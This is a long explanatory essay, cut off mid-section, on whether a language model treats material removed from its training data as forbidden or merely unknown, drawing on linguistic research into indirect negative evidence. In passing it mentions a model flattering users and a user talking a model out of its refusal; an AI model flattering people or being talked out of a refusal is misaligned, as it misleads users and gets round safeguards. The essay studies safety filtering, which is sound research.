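# Can a model learn that something is forbidden purely from its absence in training data?

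## Gaps in what a learner sees, and what filtering removes

A sentence may go unheard because it breaks a rule of the language or because nobody has had occasion to say it. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (Leong and Linzen, 2024) gives an English example of each: "One hour was lasted by the meeting" and "The editor was defenestrated by the writer". An English speaker has probably never heard either. *Defenestrate* (to throw someone out of a window) is a rare verb, and only about one utterance in ten uses the passive voice, so a speaker is very unlikely to have heard it in the passive, possibly as unlikely as to have heard *last* in the passive. Yet speakers accept the sentence about the editor and reject the one about the hour.

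Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that has gaps of both sorts. Most possible sentences never occur in it, and developers deliberately remove some material, such as passages that could help someone make a biological weapon. A model trained on what is left might treat the missing material as off limits, or it might know nothing about it. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the model to behave well.

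### Accidental and systematic gaps

An accidental gap is something that is allowed but happens not to occur in the data a learner has seen. A systematic gap is something that does not occur because a rule or convention excludes it. For example, English has no word *zake*, but it could acquire one, since *zake* would sound much like *cake* or *lake*. English also has no word *pfnk*, and will not acquire it, because an English word needs a vowel. For most people, the defenestrated editor is an accidental gap and the lasted hour is a systematic one.

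Ungrammatical sentences and grammatical sentences that a learner has never heard both appear zero times in what the learner has heard. People can still tell them apart, and Noam Chomsky put this ability at the centre of linguistics in 1955. *The Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lasnik and Lidz, 2016) quotes his observation that a speaker can pick out the grammatical utterances even among those "that he has never heard and might never produce".

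The sorting is unlikely to be wholly inborn, because the exceptions differ from language to language. *Have* resists the passive in English, but Leong and Linzen cite a sentence in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, that translates as "Two buttons are had by the shirt". Children must somehow learn from the speech around them which verbs are exceptions.

### Evidence with and without correction

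Positive evidence is information that a form is allowed, and negative evidence is information that it is not. Either can be direct or indirect, which gives the four kinds that Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set out. For the passive they look like this:

| Kind of evidence | What the learner has to go on | Example |
|---|---|---|
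| Direct positive | The form itself | Somebody says "The cup was pushed by a boy" |
| Indirect positive | Related material from which the learner infers that an unseen form is possible | *Defenestrate* turns up in the active, and many similar verbs turn up in both voices |
| Direct negative | An explicit statement or correction | Somebody says "You can't say that an hour was lasted" |
| Indirect negative | The absence of an expected form, taken as a sign that it is not allowed | *Last* is common in the active and never turns up in the passive |

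Even direct positive evidence, in the first row, works only if the learner assumes that whatever speakers say is grammatical, as *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) notes.

Children seem to learn language without the kind of evidence in the third row. In *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) write that children do not appear to receive explicit feedback about ungrammatical utterances, or to attend to it, but acknowledge that other researchers dispute this. If they are right, it is a puzzle how children learn which utterances are ungrammatical. Linguists call this Baker's paradox, after C. L. Baker, who posed it in 1979.

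Charles Yang (2015), in *Negative Knowledge from Positive Evidence*, explains the paradox with the verb *donate*. English speakers say both "John told Bill the story" and "John told the story to Bill". They say "John donated the painting to the museum", but not "John donated the museum the painting". If a child concludes from *tell* that all such verbs work both ways, nothing adults say will expose the mistake, because every sentence they produce fits both the over-general rule and the correct one. Hsu and colleagues find the same problem in the contraction of *is*. "He's taller than she is" suggests that speakers can always contract *is*, and hearing more contractions won't reveal that "He is taller than she's" is ungrammatical.

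The opposite policy, counting every unheard form as ungrammatical, also fails because it would rule out the defenestrated editor along with most of the new things people say.

The absence of something from a learner's data is indirect negative evidence only if the learner had reason to expect it. *Learning the unlearnable* (Regier and Gahl, 2004) illustrates this with barking. Someone who has only observed dogs barking has grounds to prefer "only dogs bark" to "animals of all sorts bark". Both claims fit the observations, but if the broader one were true, the person should have observed some other animal barking by now. Much of the research on language learning concerns where such expectations come from. Two recurring proposals are preemption, in which learners avoid a form because another form with the same meaning regularly takes its place, and entrenchment, in which they avoid a new use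 of a word because they have often heard the word in other uses and never in that one.

### How developers build a model, and where filtering comes in

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the development of an AI system into stages. Before training, developers collect text, much of it from the internet, then clean it, delete duplicates and filter out unwanted material.

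The model then goes through pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Tokens are the units of text a model handles, such as common words, pieces of rarer words, and punctuation marks. GPT-2, for example, splits *approximated* into *approx* and *imated* (Leong and Linzen, 2023, *Language Models Can Learn Exceptions to Syntactic Rules*). At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Repeating this across the whole body of text produces a base model, which can continue almost any passage but has not been trained to behave as an assistant.

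Pretraining text consists mostly of positive evidence, though the internet also has grammar handbooks, codes of conduct and many posts telling people what not to do. Post-training teaches a model how to respond, including when to refuse, and is the nearest thing in the model's history to a parent's correction. Developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of text, such as examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

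Pretraining data filtering removes chosen material before or during pretraining so that the model never learns it. A document-level filter keeps or drops whole documents. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes one for biology that could be relevant to weapons. The filter first searches each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two listed terms go straight into the training set. The rest go to a classifier, a small model that estimates from the content how likely a document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter drops those that score above a threshold. A stricter version skips the classifier and drops every document with two or more listed terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents.

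Filtering individual tokens is more precise than filtering whole documents. If an English page contains a single French phrase, a document filter aimed at French must either discard the whole page or keep the phrase. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) label individual tokens, using medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject, and treat the labelled tokens in one of two ways. With loss masking, the tokens stay in the text as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder marking hidden text replaces each token, and the model isn't trained to predict the placeholder either.

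Of these methods, only dropping a document comes close to pure absence, and even then other documents may mention the missing subject in passing. A placeholder shows the model that something was there, and loss masking leaves the forbidden words in the model's input.

### Unlikely, unknown and forbidden

Absence from the training text could leave a model in any of three conditions, and each needs its own test.

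The model may find something *unlikely*. To measure this, researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the successive tokens of a sentence:

log P(sentence) = log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + log P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + …

The total is never the logarithm of zero. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, observe that language models by their nature give every string some probability, and that this is desirable, because a useful model has to cope with ungrammatical input. So a low score has to be low compared with something, and the choice of comparison matters. Hu and colleagues break the probability of a string *s* into parts:

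P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum runs over every message *m* that the string might express and both values of *g*, which records whether the speaker expressed the message grammatically. A string can therefore score badly because it breaks a rule or because hardly anyone wants to say what it means. "He went to the store herself" is ungrammatical, but a model may still assign it a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because sentences about a "he" are much more common than sentences about a Cordelia. The usual remedy is a minimal pair, two sentences with nearly the same message that differ in one point of grammar. Critics object that people can reject a bad sentence without having a good one beside it. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) instead uses a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity.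 One version of the probe is trained on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that it cannot succeed by tracking probability alone.

The material may instead be *unknown* to the model. This is ignorance, which means lacking the knowledge to do something, whether or not one is willing to do it. A test for ignorance has to check whether the model gives wrong answers even when it is willing to answer, because a model that refuses also fails to give the right answer. O'Brien and colleagues gave four-option multiple-choice questions to filtered models that had never been trained as assistants. A model with no knowledge of the subject should get about a quarter of them right. Wrong answers can still mislead, because a model may know the subject but not a word used in the question. Hu and colleagues imagine a model that has never come across the word "grammatical".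 It could have a full command of English sentence structure and still be unable to answer the question "Is this sentence grammatical?"

Or the model may treat something as *forbidden*. A prohibition is a learned rule for recognising disallowed cases and declining them. To show that it has learned one, the model must decline disallowed cases, even in unfamiliar wording, and still answer harmless questions that resemble them. A model that refuses everything has not learned a prohibition on anything in particular. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that not knowing a subject could interfere with treating it as forbidden, since a model might need to know the subject to recognise a request about it and refuse.

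Suppose a developer removes every page about chess openings from the training text but leaves in the rules of the game. When a user asks how Black begins the Sicilian Defence, the model gives a wrong answer instead of refusing. (The correct answer is to move a pawn to c5 after White opens with the king's pawn.) The model lacks knowledge of openings but hasn't learned that they are forbidden, so if the user pasted in a page from an opening manual, it would have no learned reason to decline to discuss it.

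Another model might be trained on all those pages and then trained to refuse questions about openings. A user who talks this model out of its refusal gets the Sicilian Defence at once, whereas the model that never saw those pages can't provide it until somebody supplies the information.

Finally, a model trained with the chess pages left in and without refusal training gives a very low probability to a game in which White opens with a4, because few people play that move. It can still name the move as the Ware Opening and explain it to anyone who asks.

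### The question, and why grammar is only an analogy

Suppose something never appears in the text a model trains on, no passage says it is disallowed, and post-training never addresses it. Will the model recognise a new case of it as disallowed and decline? If the model assigned it a low probability or gave a wrong answer, that would not settle the question.

Training data may lack a subject, as with the openings, or examples of a disposition, such as a tendency to flatter the user. Ignorance is a poor safeguard against a disposition that needs no special knowledge. For example, a model can flatter users without having learned about flattery.

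A filter excludes text according to a rule, so the gap it leaves is systematic. But the rule is in the developer's code, not in the text. Unless something in the remaining text reveals the rule, the model has the same problem as with *last* and *defenestrate*, where an absence that reflects a rule looks the same as one that doesn't.

Linguistics can help with this problem only by analogy, since "ungrammatical" and "forbidden" are different norms. An ungrammatical sentence is a slip that listeners usually understand anyway, whereas a forbidden answer may be in flawless English but is one that somebody ought not to give. The evidence also differs. *Last* is a common verb, so a learner often meets it where a passive could have appeared but did not. A model trained without a subject may never see a context where that subject could have appeared. To apply a finding about grammar to filtering,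 one would have to show that the remaining text led the model to expect the missing material, and that the model then refuses requests for that material rather than merely not producing it.

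## When absence counts as evidence

How strongly an absence counts as evidence depends on how often the missing thing should have appeared. *Inference about absence* (2025) gives the example of a shopper who smells no durian, a pungent fruit, and concludes that the shop has none. The conclusion is sound only if the shopper would almost certainly have smelled a nearby durian. The same test applies to sentences, where it can be quantified.

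### The expected count

Suppose a learner is weighing two hypotheses about a form: either it is not allowed, or it is allowed and speakers use it now and then. Let λ be the number of times the learner should have met the form by now if it is allowed. If occurrences are independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of meeting none is e^(−λ). If the form is not allowed, and speakers never slip, the chance of meeting none is 1. Bayes' rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

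P(not allowed | none seen) = p / (p + (1 − p) × e^(−λ))

where p is the probability that the learner gave to "not allowed" beforehand.

If p = 0.1 and the learner should have seen the form once (λ = 1), the probability that it is not allowed rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.37), or about 0.23. If the learner should have seen it five times, the probability rises to about 0.94. The two hypotheses are equally likely at λ = 2.2. If λ is close to zero, the probability stays close to 0.1, however much other text the learner has read.

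Leong and Linzen ran a parser, a program that labels grammatical structure, over 100 million words of web text. It found *last* in 723 active sentences with an object and in 4 passive ones. *Drop*, which speakers readily use in the passive, appeared in 3,279 active and 1,146 passive sentences, about one passive for every 2.9 actives. At that rate, *last* should have had about 250 passives. A rare verb like *defenestrate* might appear only three times in the active, so at the same rate we would expect about one passive. Finding none would raise the learner's probability that the passive is forbidden only from 0.1 to 0.23.

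Some of the four passives may be parsing errors, since 10 of the 500 supposed passives that Leong and Linzen checked by hand turned out to be something else. Speakers make mistakes too, so a careful learner would expect a few apparent examples even of a disallowed form. This hardly matters for *last*, because if 250 passives were expected, the chance of seeing exactly four would be less than one in 10^100.

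That tiny number wrongly assumes that all verbs share one passive rate, when rates vary and *drop* has a high one. At the average rate of about one passive in ten utterances, *last* should have had about 80 passives, still far more than the four it had. The verb with three active uses should have had only a third of a passive, so finding none would be almost no evidence that the passive is forbidden. The counts also don't closely match what speakers accept. *Resemble* had a higher ratio of actives to passives than *last* or *cost*, but people found its passive more acceptable.

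The calculation counts against the verb being allowed in the passive and used that way as often as *drop*. But four passives in 727 sentences is also what one would expect if the passive were allowed but people rarely used it.

Clark and Lappin (2009), in *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, split the inference into two steps. The learner first goes from "never seen" to "improbable", which requires little more than hearing a fair sample of sentences. Even this is an idealisation, since answers follow questions and one topic runs through many sentences. The learner then goes from "improbable" to "ungrammatical", which requires more, because a sentence can also be improbable because it is long, contains rare words or expresses an odd thought. Clark and Lappin's example is a child who has heard thousands of sentences such as "I am tired" and "He is tired" but never "He am tired". "He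 am tired" is as short as the others and would be just as useful, so it is hard to see what except grammar could explain its absence.

A learner can also do without the premise of a shared rate by estimating how much verbs differ. *Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) uses a statistical model that does this. The model estimates from the whole language how common each sentence pattern is on average and how strongly individual verbs keep to a single pattern. If most verbs keep to one, it needs only a few uses of a new verb to infer that this verb does too. But the second step, from "very rare" to "not allowed", remains. The researchers make it by definition, counting a pattern as ungrammatical for a verb when its estimated probability falls below a small threshold.

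### Gold's theorem and the malicious teacher

For a long time, many researchers thought mathematics had shown that learners could not get this far. In 1967 E. Mark Gold studied a learner that knows a list of candidate languages, receives the sentences of one of them one at a time, and guesses after each sentence which language it is. The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses stop changing and are right. It must do this for every language on the list and every order of presentation in which each sentence appears at least once.

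Suppose the only sentences are laughs. One candidate language allows at most one "ha", the next at most two, and so on, and a final candidate allows laughs of any length. The teacher repeats "ha" until the learner guesses that the limit is one. A successful learner must eventually guess this, since the limit might really be one. The teacher then repeats "ha ha" until the learner guesses two, and continues this way forever. Every laugh eventually appears, so this is a valid presentation of the language without a limit, but the learner never stops changing its guess. A learner that instead settles on "no limit" at some point will be wrong if the true limit is the longest laugh so far, and no later sentence will contradict its guess.

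Gold proved that no learner can identify every regular language from positive examples alone, even though the regular languages are among the simplest in formal grammar. A learner can identify far richer classes if a teacher also labels strings as in or out of the language. Johnson (2004) describes how the theorem came to be used as the mathematical form of an argument for innate knowledge. According to that argument, children don't receive negative evidence, so something must keep them from adopting a grammar that permits too much, and since they could not have learned it, they must have been born with it.

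Under the theorem, absence doesn't count as evidence, because the teacher could still present "He am tired" after millions of sentences without it. Clark and Lappin reply that it is unreasonable to require success on every presentation, because this treats the people around a child as an adversary who might withhold sentences to confuse the learner. Real speakers choose their sentences by using the language the child is learning.

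Adding probabilities to Gold's setting isn't enough, because an adversary who can choose them can make a permitted sentence so rare that no learner will ever come across it. Clark and Lappin therefore propose a minimum probability for each permitted sentence, which can depend on its length and its words. A single minimum for all sentences wouldn't work, because a language with infinitely many sentences must have some with arbitrarily low probabilities. If a sentence turns up less often than its minimum requires, the learner can conclude that it is ungrammatical. By the same reasoning, a single sighting doesn't make a sentence grammatical, which seems the right way to treat the four passives of *last*.

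The floor serves the same purpose as λ and has the same limit. The learner can test only sentences that, in Clark and Lappin's words, "would be frequent if they were grammatical". They argue that some such floor must exist, since children hear some ungrammatical sentences and learn the language anyway. They don't establish what it is, and they say they are not offering a direct model of how children learn. Their reply means that Gold's theorem can't be used to prove that absence is useless. Experiments are needed to determine how much children actually learn from absence.

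### The size principle

Absence can also narrow down the meaning of a word, which is how Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) explained word learning. Suppose somebody points to three Dalmatians and calls each a *dax*. Both "Dalmatian" and "dog" fit all three examples, but if the word meant "dog", it would be a strange coincidence that no poodle or terrier came up.

This is the size principle. In the formulation of Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, hypotheses that pick out fewer objects should contribute more to a learner's generalisations. If the speaker chooses n examples at random from everything the word covers, then

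P(examples | meaning) = (1 / number of things the word covers)^n

A picture book has 20 dogs, 5 of them Dalmatians, and a learner sees a new word applied to three pictures picked at random from those it describes, with repeats allowed. The chance of picking three particular Dalmatians in order is 1 in 125 if the word means "Dalmatian" and 1 in 8,000 if it means "dog", so the examples favour the narrow meaning by 64 to 1. Counting absences gives the same figure, because if the word meant "dog", the chance of seeing no other breed in three picks would be (1/4)³, or 1 in 64.

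Peterson and Griffiths found support for the principle in a variety of datasets, but it can be fragile in practice. In one study of word learning, the effect did not appear when learners saw the examples one at a time instead of all together.

### How the examples were chosen

The 64 to 1 ratio depends on the speaker having picked the examples *because* they were daxes. Psychologists call this strong sampling, meaning that the examples come from inside the category or language the learner is trying to identify. Under weak sampling, the learner assumes no such connection. For example, someone might pick three animals for some other reason and then say whether each one is a dax. Three Dalmatians are then equally likely whichever meaning is right, so the ratio is 1 to 1 and the absence of poodles isn't evidence for either meaning.

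People do respond to this difference, though less than first reported. In another paper from 2007, Xu and Tenenbaum showed 14 adults and 24 children three examples of a new word, all of the same narrow kind. In one condition, a teacher who knew the word picked all three. In the other, the learners picked two of the three themselves and were told they were right. Both age groups understood the word more narrowly when the teacher picked the examples. In *Understanding the Effect of Social Context on Learning* (2016), Lewis and Frank repeated the experiment five times, with 1,185 people in all. The effect was in the same direction each time, but it was statistically significant in only two of the five. Pooled with the original data, the effect was about half a standard deviation, roughly a third of the original estimate.

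Those experiments were about words. For grammar, the closest test comes from Hsu and Griffiths (2016), in *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning*. They taught adults a small invented language in which cartoon animals did things to one another. It had four verbs and three possible word orders, and one combination never appeared:

| Verb | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
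|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 correct | 9 correct | 6 incorrect |
| Second | 3 incorrect | 18 correct | 3 incorrect |
| Third | 18 correct | 3 incorrect | 3 incorrect |
| Fourth | 18 correct | never shown | 6 incorrect |

If the fourth verb divided its correct uses equally between the two orders, as the first verb does, learners should have seen it in order 2 about 18 times. Its absence there suggests that the combination is wrong. But order 2 was usually correct for the other verbs, so a learner who judges the fourth verb by its resemblance to them would accept the combination.

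Everyone in the first experiment saw the same 96 sentences and was told which were correct. For 11 people, the correct sentences came from an adult who was "always correct" and the incorrect ones from a child who was always wrong. This was meant to suggest strong sampling, with the adult speaking the language naturally. The other 11 guessed whether each sentence was correct and then got feedback, as in a quiz where the sentences could have come from anywhere. The first group overwhelmingly rejected the missing combination, while most of the second group accepted it (χ² = 7.28, p < 0.01).

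Hsu and Griffiths found the same difference when they tested 50 people on a language with an extra verb that worked in two orders (χ² = 7.61), and again when they tested 80 people on a rule about contractions (χ² = 7.87).

The participants also described scenes in their own words. Most people in the quiz group had accepted the missing combination, yet they used it in only 20 per cent of their sentences with that verb. The two groups didn't differ reliably on this measure. So the quiz group had learned that the combination was rare without concluding that it was wrong, a distinction that a low probability in a language model tends not to capture.

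These results call for caution. The people who heard the adult speaker were stricter in general. They accepted the first verb, which did work in two orders, only about 70 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent in the quiz group. They had also heard incorrect sentences from the child, although they said afterwards that they had ignored them, according to Hsu and Griffiths' 2009 report of the first experiment. When the researchers ran a version without incorrect sentences for this group, the difference between the groups was only marginally significant. All the participants were adults, so the results show that people can reason in both ways but don't show which way children reason.

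### When somebody has removed the item

A gap in the data can mean that the form is not allowed, or that it is allowed but happened not to come up. If the data was filtered, it can also mean that someone removed the form.

Suppose the learner knows that a filter deletes every instance of the form, whether it is allowed or not. The chance of seeing none is then 1 if the form is not allowed, and it is also 1 if the form is allowed. The term e^(−λ) drops out of the calculation:

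P(not allowed | none seen) = (0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.1

The learner can't infer anything from the form's absence, because the filter would have removed every instance, whether there would otherwise have been five or 250.

Often a learner would only suspect a filter. Let r be the probability that somebody has removed the form, again regardless of whether it is allowed. The chance of seeing no instances of an allowed form is then r + (1 − r) × e^(−λ). Starting from 0.1 as before, the probability that the form is not allowed becomes:

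| Expected count if allowed and unfiltered | No filter (r = 0) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | Certain filter (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 250 | almost 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Even a one-in-ten suspicion that the text was filtered keeps the probability from rising above about 0.53, however large the expected count. Reading more text won't help if all of it has been through the same filter.

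Clark and Lappin require that no pattern of sentence probabilities fit two different languages, because a learner could never tell which language such a pattern came from. Every learner needs this assumption, but a filter violates it, because a version of English in which *drop* has no passive would produce the same text as ordinary English with every passive of *drop* deleted.

The evidence cancels out only if the filter is equally likely to remove allowed and disallowed forms. If a learner knew that developers delete only what they consider forbidden, and found out that they had deleted a form, it could infer that they considered that form forbidden. But it would need to know the filter's purpose, which it can't infer from the gap alone.

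People seem to grasp the principle without doing the algebra. In *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019) told 100 students that they were scientists on an unexplored island. All the students saw 20 small birds, all with "plaxium blood". Half understood that the expedition had collected only small birds. This known filter would have excluded large birds whether or not they had plaxium blood. The other half understood that the expedition had collected only animals that tested positive for plaxium, so any large bird with plaxium blood could have been in the sample. This second group was more inclined to think that other animals lacked plaxium blood. The data were about 14 times more likely if the cover story affected the students' judgments than if it had no effect.

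Half of the students in each group also saw five other animals that did not have plaxium blood. This explicit evidence sharply reduced generalisation among students who knew that the expedition had collected only small birds. It made little difference to the others, who had already drawn much the same conclusion from the absence of other animals in the sample.

In a second experiment, 225 people learned about rocks on an imaginary planet. The cover story was either that a robot's claw was too small for large rocks or that the robot picked out rocks with a plaxium-sensitive camera. Which story people got made no clear difference after two small rocks, but it made a marked difference after six and a larger one after twelve, as the calculation predicts when the expected count grows.

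People were less reliable at taking into account how common the missing thing was. If large rocks are scarce, their absence should mean less, but a third experiment with 789 people showed no clear sign that scarcity weakened the effect of the cover story. With a fourth experiment added, Hayes and colleagues conclude that scarcity does matter.

### A learner that does not know about the filter

One could object that this argument assumes a learner that knows about the filter, and a learner that doesn't would indeed draw a conclusion from the absence. It is in the first column of the table, where r = 0, and an expected count of five takes it to 0.94. But that figure comes from comparing only two hypotheses, and a learner faced with a missing subject has others to consider. Whether training a model to predict the next token amounts to this kind of reasoning is a separate question.

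*When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) distinguishes two things people may infer when an event is absent: that it is possible but hasn't happened yet, or that it never happens. Neither means that the event is forbidden. Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 0.80 that a subject is common, 0.15 that it is extremely rare or doesn't exist, and 0.05 that it is forbidden and people therefore never mention it. If a common subject would be expected to come up five times and this one never does, the probability that it is common falls to about 0.03. The probability that it is rare or non-existent rises to 0.73, and the probability that it is forbidden rises to 0.24. The absence is equally likely under these last two hypotheses, so the odds between them are still three to one.

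The learner can separate them with *last*, because people constantly say how long things last, so a lack of interest in the topic can't explain the missing passive. There is no such clue when a whole subject has been removed. The model in the previous section never saw a page about chess openings. If the remaining text led it to expect such pages, the natural conclusion would be that players don't study openings, or have no names for them. A ban would be a less plausible explanation, because people usually write about what they ban. They state the rule, complain about it and report on those who break it, and a filter that removed the subject thoroughly would have removed all of that too.

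The unaware learner should therefore conclude that the thing is rare or does not exist. That belief is false and gives the learner no reason to decline questions about the subject. The quiz group in Hsu and Griffiths' experiment were in a similar position. They seldom used the missing combination, but most said it was correct when the researchers showed it to them.

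## How speakers learn that a possible sentence is not used

To estimate how often a missing form should have turned up, a learner needs to know which occasions to count. English speakers say "the sleepy cat" but avoid "the asleep cat". Under entrenchment, every sentence with *asleep* in it counts as a missed chance to say "the asleep cat". Under preemption, only some of those sentences count, such as those in which a speaker wanted to single out one cat from several and said "the cat that's asleep".

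### Entrenchment and preemption

Under entrenchment, each time learners hear a word in some other pattern, they become more confident that it doesn't belong in the pattern where they have never heard it, whatever the sentences mean. Preemption, as Boyd and Goldberg describe it in *Learning What NOT to Say* (2011), depends on meaning, because the learner has to hear one form where another with much the same meaning would have suited at least as well. One such case is only weak evidence that the other form isn't used, since the speaker may have had a subtle reason for the choice or made a slip, so the learner needs many such cases.

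| Form that speakers avoid | Uses that preempt it | Other uses that entrench the word elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| the asleep cat | the cat that's asleep | The cat is asleep |
| donate the library the books | donate the books to the library | She donates every year |
| laugh the baby | make the baby laugh | The baby laughed |

Every preempting use in the table contains the word in question, so it also adds to that word's entrenchment. For example, "make the baby laugh" is a use of *laugh*. A common verb usually has many preempting and entrenching uses.

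Because of this overlap, a corpus, a collection of real speech or writing, rarely shows which kind of use taught speakers to avoid a form. In 1999 Brooks and colleagues found that children were more willing to accept *vanish* than *disappear* in sentences like "The magician vanished the woman". Entrenchment can explain this, since *disappear* is the more common verb. But Boyd and Goldberg searched a corpus of 400 million words and found that "make something disappear" was ten times as frequent as "make something vanish", so preemption also predicts the children's preference.

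The two theories do differ over creative uses of common verbs. Anatol Stefanowitsch proposed in 2008 that learners compare expected with actual counts, as in the calculation for *last*. In his corpus of 136,551 verbs, *say* occurred 3,333 times and the pattern of "tell Sue something" occurred 1,824 times. If verbs and patterns combined freely, *say* should have appeared in that pattern 1,824 × 3,333 / 136,551 times, or about 45. It never did, so a learner could come to avoid "Dad said Sue something nice".

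Boyd and Goldberg object that the same arithmetic would rule out sentences that people find acceptable. *Swim*, *snore* and *sneeze* are common verbs that hardly ever take an object, yet a dinosaur in a children's book "swam his friends to the mainland", and people talk of snoring their heads off. The method also can't explain why speakers reject some rare verbs in rare patterns, because the expected count there is too low for absence to mean much, as it is with *defenestrate*.

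Preemption allows the dinosaur sentence "he swam his friends to the mainland" because "he swam" describes a different event and so doesn't compete with it. In *Judgment evidence for statistical preemption*, Robenalt and Goldberg (2015) tested whether a verb's frequency always affects how acceptable people find a new use of it. People preferred "vanish" a rabbit to "disappear" a rabbit, although *disappear* is the more common verb. But they found it equally acceptable for a lifeguard to "swim" or "backstroke" children to shore, even though *swim* is far more common than *backstroke*. The magician's sentence has a ready alternative, "make the rabbit disappear", and the lifeguard's has none. This favours preemption, because frequency mattered only where there was a competitor.

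One difficulty for preemption is that two sentence patterns almost never have exactly the same use. Hearing "She told the story to Bill" doesn't stop anyone from saying "She told Bill the story", so it isn't obvious why "She donated the books to the library" should count against "She donated the library the books". Boyd and Goldberg answer that the learner must attend to the context. If someone asks what Maria did for the library, a natural answer with *give* is "She gave it some books", but with *donate* the answer is "She donated some books to it", even though the context suits the order used with *give*. After enough cases like this, the learner can conclude that *donate* doesn't allow that order.

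When an adult rewords a child's mistake, the child gets especially clear evidence that the form they just used is not the usual one. Chouinard and Clark found in 2003 that adults reworded up to two-thirds of the errors of five two-year-olds. But four of the five parents had been to college, and Boyd and Goldberg suspect that the tape recorder encouraged them to reword more. *How Do Children Restrict Their Linguistic Generalizations?* points out that adults also reject errors with very rare verbs, such as "The funny clown chuckled Lisa", even though they have probably never made these errors and so never heard anyone reword them.

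### The asleep cat in the laboratory

*Asleep* is one of a small group of adjectives, including *afraid*, *alive* and *afloat*, that consist of *a-* and a recognisable stem. Speakers avoid putting them before a noun. Neither meaning nor sound explains this, because speakers accept "the frightened child" and "the floating ship", which have similar meanings, and "the astute comment", which has a similar sound. Many of these words began as prepositional phrases (*asleep* comes from the Old English for "on sleep"), but few speakers know that history, so they must have learned the restriction in some other way.

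Boyd and Goldberg ran three experiments with native English-speaking students at Princeton. The students saw pairs of animals on a screen, each with a word beneath it. One animal moved to a star, and the student had to say which one, using the exact word. If the word was *asleep*, they could say "The asleep cow moved to the star" or "The cow that's asleep moved to the star".

Each student described animals with sixteen test words. Four were familiar a-adjectives, and four were ordinary adjectives with similar meanings, such as *sleepy*. Four were invented words that resembled a-adjectives (*ablim*, *adax*, *afraz* and *agask*), and four were other invented words, such as *chammy*. Another sixteen slides called for one sentence type or the other, to keep the students from settling into a habit.

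Beforehand the experimenter worked through twelve slides, supposedly to demonstrate the task. Only these demonstrations differed between the experiments:

- In the first experiment, with 20 students, the experimenter used no a-adjectives at all.
- In the second, with 20 others, the experimenter used two of the invented a-adjectives three times each, in sentences like "The pig that was ablim moved to the star".
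- In the third, with 21 others, the two words again appeared three times each, but in sentences like "The hamster that's ablim and proud of himself moved to the star".

English does not allow "the proud of himself hamster", so the experimenter in the third experiment had to put the description after the noun, whether or not *ablim* can go before one. The sentence therefore carried no information about *ablim*. The table gives the percentage of descriptions in which students put the word before the noun.

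| Word the student had to use | No a-adjectives demonstrated | "that was ablim" | "that's ablim and proud of himself" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar a-adjective (*asleep*) | 20 | 14 | 31 |
| Familiar ordinary adjective (*sleepy*) | 78 | 90 | 94 |
| Invented a-adjective (*ablim*) | 62 | 24 | 89 |
| Other invented adjective (*chammy*) | 88 | 94 | 99 |

Even without a demonstration, students put words like *ablim* before the noun less often than words like *chammy*, so they had already extended the restriction slightly to words they had never heard. After a demonstration of six informative sentences, students put invented a-adjectives before the noun 24 per cent of the time, down from 62 per cent and close to the figure for *asleep* and similar words. The reduction extended to the two invented a-adjectives that weren't in the demonstration. Students put these before the noun 28 per cent of the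 time, compared with 20 per cent for the two they had heard, a difference that could easily be chance.

Students who heard the uninformative sentences put invented a-adjectives before the noun 89 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the other group. Both groups had heard the same two words equally often and in the same position. Simple entrenchment predicts the same result for both groups, so it can't account for the gap. Boyd and Goldberg conclude that people discount an alternative form when something else explains why a speaker used it.

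Such discounting doesn't seem to require much sophistication. Boyd and Goldberg cite a 2002 experiment in which 14-month-old infants watched an adult turn on a light with her head. A week later, most of the infants used their heads too if the adult's hands had been free, but most used their hands if she had been holding a blanket around herself.

The adjective experiments are limited as evidence about forbidden forms because they measured what students said, and people can avoid a combination they accept as correct, as Hsu and Griffiths' quiz group did. The students were also adults who already knew how *asleep* works. Boyd and Goldberg acknowledge that six sentences may have been enough only because *ablim* could join a category the students had formed long before. Only two of the 61 students showed any awareness of the restriction when asked afterwards, and those two were excluded from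 the analysis.

### Learning the restriction from what people do say

Yang argues that children can't have learned about *asleep* through preemption, because they hardly ever hear the sentences that preemption requires. In a corpus of just over 180,000 utterances addressed to children, he found 65 (about one in 2,800) with an adjective in a relative clause, like "anything that is sharp". These contained 46 different adjectives, so most appeared in this position only once.

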